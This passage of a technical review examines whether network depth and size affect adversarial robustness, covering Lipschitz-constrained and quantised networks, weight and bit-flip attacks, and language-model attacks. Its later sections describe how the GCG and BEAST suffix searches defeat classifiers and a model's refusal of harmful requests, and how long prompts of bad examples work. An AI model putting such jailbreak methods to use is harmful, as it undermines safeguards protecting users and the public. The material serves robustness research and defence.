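This changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s - \beta s^3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value of 1.5 falls to 1.31, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.54, and a value of 1 stays the same. The next training step can push the values away from 1 again, so the matrices are only approximately orthogonal and the limit on the gain is not strict.

Residual connections need a separate change, because adding a branch's input to its output can double a perturbation even when the branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the branch and $\alpha$ is learned in training and kept between 0 and 1. With this average, the block can enlarge a perturbation only if the branch does.

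Their networks matched the best accuracies of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They were also more robust and trained faster than the same networks without the constraints. The penalty limits a network's gain by lowering large singular values, but it also raises small ones, which changes how well the network trains.

### Defensive Quantization

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) applied the same penalty to quantised networks, which round their numbers to a few bits to save memory and computation. Rounding can remove a small perturbation, but it can also enlarge one. Suppose a layer rounds activations to eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 6, about 0.86 apart. A change from 0.5 to 0.7 disappears, because both values round to 0.86. A change from 0.40 to 0.45 crosses the midpoint between the two lowest levels, so the rounded value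 jumps from 0 to 0.86.

Lin and colleagues measured how rounding changes the relative perturbation after the first layer of a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels, trained on CIFAR-10. Rounding to three bits reduced the relative perturbation when the attack budget was small and enlarged it when the budget was above 3 brightness steps. In a quantised VGG-16, the relative perturbation grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. They concluded that growth in the early layers makes the perturbation large enough for later rounding to enlarge it further.

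The orthogonality penalty and the weighted averages were added to limit how much a perturbation grows between layers. The table shows the accuracy of a 28-layer Wide ResNet on clean images and on images attacked with FGSM, where each pixel value can change by at most 8 brightness steps.

| Penalty strength β | Full precision: clean | Full precision: FGSM | 4-bit: clean | 4-bit: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
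| None | 94.8% | 39.3% | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 0.0003 | 95.3% | 41.8% | 95.1% | 39.8% |
| 0.0006 | 95.6% | 45.7% | 95.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.001 | 95.9% | 49.1% | 95.8% | 49.8% |

These results come close to the causal test because the depth is fixed, clean accuracy hardly changes, and accuracy under attack rises with each increase in the penalty. The penalty also removes the disadvantage of rounding. But the improvement under single-step FGSM could come from gradient masking.

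Lin and colleagues also attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD at this budget, and with PGD examples transferred from a separately trained VGG-16. In these tests, the networks with Defensive Quantization used one-bit activations and a penalty strength of 0.002.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 64% |
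| Ordinary training with Defensive Quantization | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Adversarial training with Defensive Quantization | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

With ordinary training, the method raised accuracy by 14 points under FGSM but only 3 under PGD, so most of the images that FGSM failed to attack still had an adversarial perturbation within the same budget. Accuracy on the transferred examples fell by 14 points, although Lin and colleagues wrote that their method consistently improved robustness to such attacks. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 5% to 10% under PGD and from 58% to 60% on transferred examples.

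The adversarially trained networks give better evidence. The method raised their accuracy by 6 points under PGD, by 3 points on transferred examples, and slightly on clean inputs. Part of the 6-point gain may still be an artefact. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attack has to compute gradients as if the rounding step passed them through unchanged, and this approximation may make it miss some adversarial inputs.

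Lin and colleagues plotted perturbation growth only for conventionally quantised networks. They did not show how much the penalty reduced this growth, so the link between less growth and higher accuracy rests on theory.

Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, repeated the experiments on quantised networks and also found them more vulnerable. In their own work they rounded weights instead of activations. If rounding changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and an attack changes its input by $\Delta x$, the layer's weighted sums change by

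$$W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x$$

The first term is the adversarial perturbation multiplied by the layer's weights, and the second is a rounding error that arises even on clean inputs. The second term can be the larger one. When Song and colleagues rounded all the weights of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to three bits, clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 19.8%. Accuracy under PGD was 19.2%, so rounding caused nearly all of the loss. Giving selected layers more bits restored clean accuracy to 83.7%.

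### Adversarial noise in the hidden layers

A designer can disturb the activations during training instead of constraining the weights, so that the later layers learn to tolerate the disturbance. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) did this with adversarial noise. Training already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every layer's activations in order to compute the gradient for the weights. The method stores this gradient and adds a scaled version of it to the same layer when the network next processes the same images. It repeats this a few times for each batch.

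Liu and colleagues tested which layers of a VGG-16 should receive the noise. The network was most robust when they added noise to only the first four layers. When they added noise to one layer at a time, it helped less the further the layer was from the input. This agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that retraining the early layers on attacked images matters most.

Their explanation uses the product of the weight matrices. Noise added at the first layer passes through all the later matrices, while noise added at the last layer passes through only one. But the product gives only an upper limit on the noise's effect, and the tests of where to add the noise used only FGSM.

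Training with hidden noise gave slightly better accuracy than adversarial training under a five-step attack, but much worse accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 trained with hidden noise had a clean accuracy of 91.7%, against 83.1% for one trained on PGD examples. Under the five-step attack, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, they scored 43.5% and 41.9%. Under PGD with the same budget, they scored 28.9% and 41.4%. The PGD results for a ResNet-18 were similar, at 29.9% with hidden noise and 41.9% with adversarial training. Hidden noise still provided some protection, since a VGG-16 with ordinary training scored 0% under PGD.

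### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Networks with a strict limit on their gain do not depend on the strength of an attack for evidence of robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, describe ways to enforce the limit. A penalty like that of Cisse and colleagues only encourages it. A stricter method trains an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and computes the layer's weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as

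$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$$

where $\exp$ is the matrix exponential. Another approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, which largely removes the usual problem of a loose product bound. The guaranteed L2 radius at an input with margin $m$ is $m/\sqrt{2}$, and computing it takes one forward pass. Within that radius the network's answer cannot change, but it may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose guaranteed radius is at least a stated value.

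Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary 56-layer ResNet with a 1-Lipschitz classifier on a CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz classifier's margin is only 0.34, but this guarantees that no perturbation smaller than about 0.24 changes its prediction. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation at least three times as large to fool the 1-Lipschitz classifier, even though its margin is thirty times smaller.

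A 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy may separate the classes by very little, which leaves its certified radii close to zero. Useful certificates therefore also require training for a large margin. One loss function is positive whenever the margin is below $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius to be certified. For a radius of 1, the network needs a margin of at least 1.41.

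Another method divides the scores by a constant called the temperature before computing the usual loss. Suppose the correct class leads nine tied rivals by 0.34. At a temperature of 1, the network gives the correct class a probability of 13.5%, so training keeps pushing for a larger margin. At 0.1, the probability is about 77%, and the pressure is much weaker. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy more.

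ReLUs do not suit plain 1-Lipschitz networks because they set negative values to zero, which can shrink the signal, and later layers are not allowed to amplify it. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use other functions, such as one that sorts activations within small groups, which rearranges the values without shrinking them.

The guarantee also depends on correct arithmetic. A common method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the gain and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a check of GloRo, a published certifier, that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but a search found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than GloRo had left uncertified.

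Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that even a certifier that computes exactly can be wrong about the network that runs on a computer, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers and computers round the result of each operation. He found that someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. His remedy adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores.

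### Certified accuracy and added depth

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Each block multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one position across the image, and takes the absolute value of some of the results. None of these operations can move two inputs further apart. After each training step, the method multiplies an orthogonal matrix by another one close to the identity. This keeps the matrix orthogonal apart from small errors, which accumulate and are removed at regular intervals.

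On CIFAR-10, their 512-million-parameter network, trained with additional synthetic images, had the highest certified accuracy in their comparison. Its clean accuracy was 92.7%, and it certified 81.7% of test images at an L2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. A perturbation spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values would change each value by only about 0.65 brightness steps at the smallest radius and about 2 at the largest. Adversarially trained networks classify about half the images correctly when attacks can change each value by up to 8 steps, but without a guarantee.

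Guaranteeing robustness lowers accuracy far more on ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues trained the network with two billion parameters for a radius of 36/255, it reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. When they trained it for a radius of 1, clean accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy was 22.4%. An ordinary 152-layer ResNet has a clean accuracy of about 78%.

Hu and colleagues also varied depth, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. They first held the width at 2,048 channels, then held the parameter count at about a billion by making the deeper networks narrower.

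| Layers | Clean, width 2,048 | Certified, width 2,048 | Clean, 1 billion parameters | Certified, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 50.1% | 28.9% |

At a fixed width, certified accuracy rises up to 64 layers and then levels off. At a fixed number of parameters, it is highest at 32 layers, which Hu and colleagues call the best depth. The evidence for that is thin, because the same 128-layer network with 2,048 channels has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one comparison and 28.9% in the other. Hu and colleagues do not explain this 2.1-point gap, which is larger than any difference between depths at a billion parameters.

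The proportion of correct answers that could be certified varied less. It was between 56% and 58% for every network except the eight-layer one with 2,048 channels, whose clean accuracy looks out of line with the rest. Correct answers were therefore about as easy to certify at 128 layers as at 16. Extra layers need not make a network less robust when its design prevents amplification. The experiment did not include unconstrained networks of the same depths, so it cannot show whether amplification would have made the deeper ones worse.

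Width and data had larger effects. At 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with 16 times as many parameters. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, doubling the width to 2,048 channels raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and additional images corrected it. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

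### Transformers under Lipschitz limits

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so limiting a transformer's weights cannot bound its gain unless the attention layer is modified. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention layers and residual connections, removed the normalisation layers, and limited the weight matrices throughout training.

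Their method relies on Muon, an optimiser whose weight updates have a known maximum spectral norm. Suppose each update adds at most the learning rate $\eta$ to a matrix's norm $w$, while weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the norm by $1-\lambda\eta$. Growth stops when

$$w = (1-\lambda\eta)\,w + \eta$$

which gives $w = 1/\lambda$. A weight decay of 0.5, for example, keeps the norm at or below 2. Newhouse and colleagues also developed a method that reduces mainly the largest singular values and leaves the smaller ones nearly unchanged.

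Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 that reached 60% accuracy on text by Shakespeare. On internet text, their model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to relax the limits on the layers so far that the bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant rose to $10^{264}$.

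That bound is too large to be useful as a certificate, but it does not mean that the network amplifies inputs that strongly. On a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the limits kept the largest activation to 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz limits more useful for keeping a transformer's training stable. Attacks on text change whole characters or words, so a small L2 radius does not describe them. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text classifiers that counts the edits an attacker may make.

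### Lower gain at equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues also compared two fully connected networks that each classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, with the sizes of inputs and outputs measured by root-mean-square. If the networks take 3,072 input values and produce ten scores, the corresponding L2 bounds are about 0.87 and 435.

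They attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with L2 perturbations of increasing size. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under the larger perturbations. It gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, but that probability fell slowly as the perturbations grew, while the other network's dropped sharply. A change of scale alone would not have affected accuracy under an ideal attack, so the network with the smaller bound probably also had lower gain relative to its margin.

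Newhouse and colleagues also used different optimisers for the two networks, Muon for the constrained one and AdamW, which is more common, for the other. Optimisers can lead networks to different solutions even without a limit on gain. An accuracy of 45% is also far below what good CIFAR-10 classifiers achieve. Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison of MNIST networks with and without a Jacobian penalty supports the same conclusion as Newhouse and colleagues' experiment.

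*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports two training configurations for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The configuration for accuracy reached 91.5% on clean images, while the one for robustness reached 74%, with a certifiable accuracy of 64.3%. Both networks satisfy the same limit on gain, so most of the drop to 74% comes from requiring margins wide enough to certify, rather than from the limit itself.

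The experiments are evidence that gain relative to margin affects robustness, most clearly where a penalty improved networks that already had adversarial training. They do not establish that growth through the layers explains differences between shallow and deep networks. Testing that would require training networks at several depths with and without the same constraint, measuring their gains and margins, and attacking them all with the same strong methods. If amplification makes deeper networks more vulnerable, the constraint should help the deepest networks most.

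## Attacks on weights and on language models

Some attackers can change a network's stored weights instead of its inputs, and a larger network has more weights to change. The claim about size can also be tested on language models, because developers release the same design in versions that differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Small changes to every weight

Someone who redistributes a model or breaks into the computer that stores it may be able to overwrite its parameters. Crude changes would show up as soon as the owner tested the model's accuracy. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for changes that such a test would miss. Each weight moves only slightly and clean accuracy stays nearly the same, but the network becomes much easier to fool with perturbed inputs.

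Their attack trains the weights, first to raise the loss on PGD examples and then to lower the loss on clean images relative to the loss on PGD examples. After each step, it returns every weight to within a set percentage of its original value.

Yu and colleagues attacked the weights of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, a VGG-19 and a 56-layer ResNet, and measured robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8 brightness steps. When the attack could change each weight by up to 10%, the VGG-19's clean accuracy fell from 80% to 77% and its robust accuracy from 45% to 8%. The ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 83% to 87%, but its robust accuracy fell from 49% to 1%. Random changes of up to 10% reduced robust accuracy far less, to 34% for the VGG-19 and about 46% for the ResNet.

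The ResNet's higher clean accuracy suggests that the attack works partly by undoing adversarial training, which usually reduces clean accuracy. Similarly, when Siddiqui and Breuel retrained the first modules of a robust network on clean images, the network lost its robustness.

### Why depth can help this attacker

Yu and colleagues also proved that such weights exist for plain ReLU networks that are deep enough and meet certain conditions. In the proof, the attacker adds a matrix $Q$ to a layer's weights, chosen so that $Qz = 0$, where $z$ is the vector of activations that a clean input sends into that layer. The clean input therefore produces exactly the same scores, and so the same margin, as before. A perturbed input sends slightly different activations into the layer, which $Q$ does not map to zero, so the attacker can raise the gain and make the network respond more strongly to the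 perturbation.

Every layer has room for a change of this kind, and the attacker can choose the changes so that their effects on the squared gradient at least add up. Let $R$ be the square of the first-order distance to a tie, which is the lead over a rival class divided by the gradient of that lead. Let $\gamma$ be the most that any weight may change. If two terms that do not depend on depth are left out, a network with $L$ hidden layers satisfies

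$$R_{\text{attacked}} \le \frac{4A}{4A + \gamma^2 k\,(L-1)}\; R$$

Here $\sqrt{A}$ is an upper limit on the gradient of any score, and $k$ reflects how strongly the layers respond to the input and the scores respond to the layers. Suppose $\gamma^2 k$ is a tenth of $4A$. With 11 layers, the attacker can at least halve $R$, which reduces the distance itself to 71%. With 101 layers, $R$ falls to an eleventh and the distance to 30%. The guaranteed damage grows roughly with the square root of depth, far more slowly than it would with compounding.

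By this formula, a deep enough network can lose almost all its robustness, but only if $A$ and $k$ stay the same as the network gets deeper, which isn't guaranteed in trained networks. By another of their theorems, small weight changes can also create an adversarial example near a given input in a network with a single hidden layer, if that layer is wide enough. In both cases the attacker may change every weight by the same small amount, so a larger network allows a larger total change, just as a larger image does for an attacker who may change every pixel.

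Yu and colleagues then tested depth and width separately by adding layers to the VGG-19 or widening it. They trained each version adversarially and let the attacker change each weight by up to 4%.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | After | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 80% | 77% | 45% | 30% |
| 8 more layers | 80% | 78% | 47% | 32% |
| 16 more layers | 78% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
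| 24 more layers | 79% | 73% | 43% | 20% |
| 32 more layers | 76% | 71% | 44% | 19% |
| 1.25 times the width | 80% | 76% | 42% | 29% |
| 1.5 times the width | 81% | 77% | 41% | 30% |
| 2 times the width | 78% | 74% | 44% | 31% |
| 2.5 times the width | 80% | 76% | 44% | 30% |

The attack reduced robust accuracy by 15 points in the original network and by 25 in the deepest one. The wider networks lost 11 to 14 points, even though the widest has about six times as many parameters as the original. Parameter count therefore cannot explain the trend, but depth might. The two deepest networks also lost 5 or 6 points of clean accuracy, compared with 3 for the original, so an owner would have a slightly better chance of noticing the attack. VGG networks have no residual connections, and the experiment did not repeat the depth comparison on ResNets.

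### A few flipped bits

Other attackers cannot rewrite a whole model but can cause a few faults in the memory that holds it. One technique, Rowhammer, accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced a search for the most damaging bits in quantised networks, where several flips can reduce a working classifier to random guessing. *Aegis* (2023) cites a case in which 13 flips among the 93 million bits of a ResNet-18 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping many chosen bits in real hardware is impractical, so researchers judge an attack by the number of flips it needs.

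*DeepHammer* (2020) reduced 12 combinations of network and dataset to roughly chance accuracy. The number of flips needed did not consistently fall as networks got larger, although it should have if larger networks gave this attacker more to exploit. The table shows eight of the combinations.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 21 |
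| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 61 million | 5 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 132 million | 3 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 138 million | 13 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 2.1 million | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 11 million | 24 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 21 million | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23 million | 23 |

Among the ImageNet ResNets, going from 18 layers to 50 barely changed the number of bit flips needed. VGG-16 needed four times as many flips as VGG-11, which is shallower but has almost the same number of parameters. MobileNet-V2, which is small and deep, with 54 layers, needed only two. These counts are the fewest flips that one search found, so a better search could lower any of them.

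The chosen bits clustered in the first and last few layers. *DeepHammer* attributes this to early errors growing as they pass through the network and late errors acting directly on the output. If so, error growth helps an attacker choose which layers to target, but the ResNet figures give no sign that it makes deeper networks easier to attack.

Studies suggest that widening a network helps the defender slightly. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), every method tested needed more bit flips when the network was twice as wide. The attack in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) was the least affected, needing only 2.8 more flips at four times the width. *T-BFA* (2020) explored both larger and smaller networks, among other defences, and none improved resistance significantly.

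In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that smaller language models were more susceptible to bit flips than larger ones. Part of the difference may arise because the same number of flips changes a smaller share of a larger model's bits. Comparing models at the same number of flips is still appropriate for an attacker who can cause only a fixed number of faults.

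### Parameters an attacker can use

*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) estimated that 40% to 50% of the parameters in 19 image classifiers were vulnerable, meaning that corrupting a single bit of one of them could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. This is partly because flipping one bit of a floating-point number can change its scale enormously. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.01 into about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$. If the weight is stored as an 8-bit integer, a flip can change it by only about half the format's range.

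Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that most of a quantised model's vulnerability to bit flips lies in the few small groups of parameters kept at higher precision. They tested six convolutional networks and four language models. When they spread up to 64 flips at random over all the parameters, the median accuracy of five of the six convolutional networks hardly changed, and each language model fell to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. When they confined the flips to the high-precision parameters, each of the ten models fell to chance in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. Among the language models, the smallest took the most flips.

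The low-precision weights hold more than 99.96% of the bits in these language models. A rough count suggests what happens to that share as a transformer grows. A standard layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights in its large matrices and $2d$ in its normalisation steps, which are among the parameters kept at high precision. With 8 bits for each ordinary weight and 32 for each normalisation weight, the sensitive share of the bits is about

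$$\frac{32 \times 2d}{8 \times 12d^2} = \frac{2}{3d}$$

The share of sensitive parameters is 0.03% at a width of 2,048 and 0.008% at a width of 8,192. Adding layers does not change this share. Widening a model therefore makes a random fault less likely to hit a sensitive parameter, but it does not protect against an attacker who can target these parameters.

Redundancy doesn't remove every weak point among the ordinary weights either. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with random flips in about three of every 10,000 eligible weight bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) pushed its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, above 100, and the worst pushed it to 6,442. Further tests traced such failures to single bits.

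Hardware further limits which bits an attacker can flip. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 memory modules in which a median of 33 bits per million could flip. At that rate, only about 3,000 of the ResNet-18's 93 million bits would lie on a weak cell at any one time. Extra parameters help this attacker only if they add damaging bits that memory faults can flip.

### How perturbations travel through a transformer

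Flipped bits also test whether errors grow from layer to layer. If they do, a fault in an early layer should do the most harm, because it has the most layers ahead of it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports the reverse in three language models with 28 to 32 blocks, each combining attention with a small feedforward network. Single random bit flips in the activations did the most harm in the last three or four blocks. In Microsoft's Phi, accuracy on a set of science questions was 81.3% to 82.2% for faults in any of the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% for faults in the last three. The difference is small, but it goes against compounding. The paper attributes the difference to later layers correcting part of the error.

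Other researchers follow a perturbation directly. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector through a residual connection. The running total is called the residual stream. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) shrinks one token's vector at the input and compares the residual stream after each layer with an undisturbed copy. Attention also spreads the change to later tokens.

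*Chaos in reason* (2026) used small displacements around a single token. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the model, and shrank in the last layers, so it didn't grow exponentially with depth. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (the fitted exponent was 0.993), as the first-order rule for small perturbations predicts.

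A perturbation may shrink relative to the residual stream even while its absolute size stays constant. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the norm of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows greatly across layers, while the layers' own contributions grow more slowly. If a perturbation triples early on and then stays constant while the stream grows tenfold, its relative size ends at 30% of the original value. This example combines findings from different models, so it shows only what could happen.

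The direction of a perturbation affects how fast it grows in language models, as it does in image classifiers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) treats an instruction at the start of a prompt as a perturbation, and argues that a perturbation concentrated in a few directions can grow much faster than one spread over all of them. Random faults and displacements may therefore level off in models where a deliberately chosen perturbation would keep growing.

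*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) examined GPT-2 without layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before a layer uses it. Gradients grew sharply as they passed back through the network, mostly in the deep attention blocks. Normalising only the inputs to attention's comparison of tokens kept training stable. This finding concerns training, not attacks, but it suggests that normalisation does much to limit growth in ordinary transformers.

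Tarawneh found that the deeper and wider versions of GPT-2 amplified random noise less. He considers only changes that affect the prediction a meaningful measure, because the model has about 50,000 possible next tokens and a large change in the raw scores can fall on tokens it would almost never choose.

### Why attacks on text have to search

Most people who attack a language model can change only its input text. Text is made of discrete tokens, so they can't change a word by a small amount the way they could raise a pixel value from 100 to 101. The model turns each token into a vector, and an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

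The greedy coordinate gradient attack, GCG, uses the gradient to make a shortlist instead. It adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the text, estimates from the gradient which single-token replacements would raise the attacker's chances most, and runs the model on a sample of those replacements. It keeps the best one and repeats. The test runs are necessary because replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens, so the attack explores only a tiny fraction of them.

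The attacker can use only a limited number of tokens, but there is no limit on how far each one moves the model's internal vectors. These perturbations are not small, so the claim that small perturbations grow through the layers does not cover them. A model that never amplified a small change could still give a wrong answer to a text with ten strange tokens at the end.

### Size and robustness in two model families

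In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how model size affects robustness to such attacks. The latest version, from 2025, covers ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for up to six tasks, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They also tested whether versions of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions would refuse harmful requests.

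They used GCG, BEAST (which builds its string one token at a time without gradients), and a baseline that tries random tokens. They measured the attack success rate, counting a refusal as the correct answer to a harmful request.

Without any defence, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20%. On spam, the attack was more successful against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size helped somewhat on film reviews and on judging which of two conversations is more harmless, but not on spam.

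The exception was refusing harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted GCG better than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training these versions had received. Their adversarial training experiments are consistent with this explanation. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but more computation in total because each round takes more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

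Model size also affected how well the defence worked against strings in new positions. After training against strings at the end of the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the string slightly earlier, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust to a string at the beginning.

The attacker's computation affected attack success more consistently than model size did. Success rose smoothly with the number of search steps against every model, defended or not. Larger Pythia models took more steps to attack successfully, but Qwen2.5 models of every size took a similar number. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, so larger models always took more total computation to attack.

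Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation attack and defence required. For a Pythia model of any given size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate on the spam task with less than double the computation, which favours the attacker. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

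### What model size leaves mixed together

None of these comparisons isolates depth. The smallest Pythia model has six layers and the largest 36, but the largest is also 40 times as wide. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training computation rises roughly in proportion to their parameters. If a larger model resists an attack better, the reason could be its depth, its width or its additional training computation. Qwen2.5 adds a further complication because its developers have not released the training data.

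*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) varied the number of layers in small transformers that learn a linear relationship from examples in their prompt. An attacker altered the examples to steer the prediction. Adding layers did not meaningfully improve robustness. The task is far simpler than modeling language, but this is one of the few transformer experiments that tested the effect of depth.

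### The size claim for each sense of attack surface

Extra layers or channels do not enlarge the attack surface if the term means the inputs that an attacker can change. But larger models are sometimes built to accept longer texts, which can give an attacker more input to change. Howe and colleagues cite attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour and often work better on larger models with more room for text. They add that nobody has yet separated the effect of the number of bad examples from that of a general weakness in long-context models. In the experiments with linear relationships, longer prompts made the transformers more robust if the attacker could alter a fixed number of tokens, but made almost no difference if the attacker could alter a fixed proportion.

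If the claim is about parameters, it is partly true for an attacker who can rewrite all of them. But in Yu and colleagues' experiment, extra depth helped such an attacker and extra width did not, so counting parameters gives the wrong prediction. For an attacker limited to a few faults, the evidence is against the claim. Attackers needed about as many flips for larger networks as for smaller ones, or more, with exceptions that depend on the architecture, and only a small part of the parameters are worth attacking.

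If the claim means that larger models have more convoluted decision boundaries, attacks of equal strength should succeed more often on them. This was true of the Pythia models in spam detection over part of their size range, but the opposite was true in classifying film reviews. With adversarial training, larger language models became robust in fewer rounds, and larger image classifiers usually ended up more robust too. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can fool a model through its inputs.
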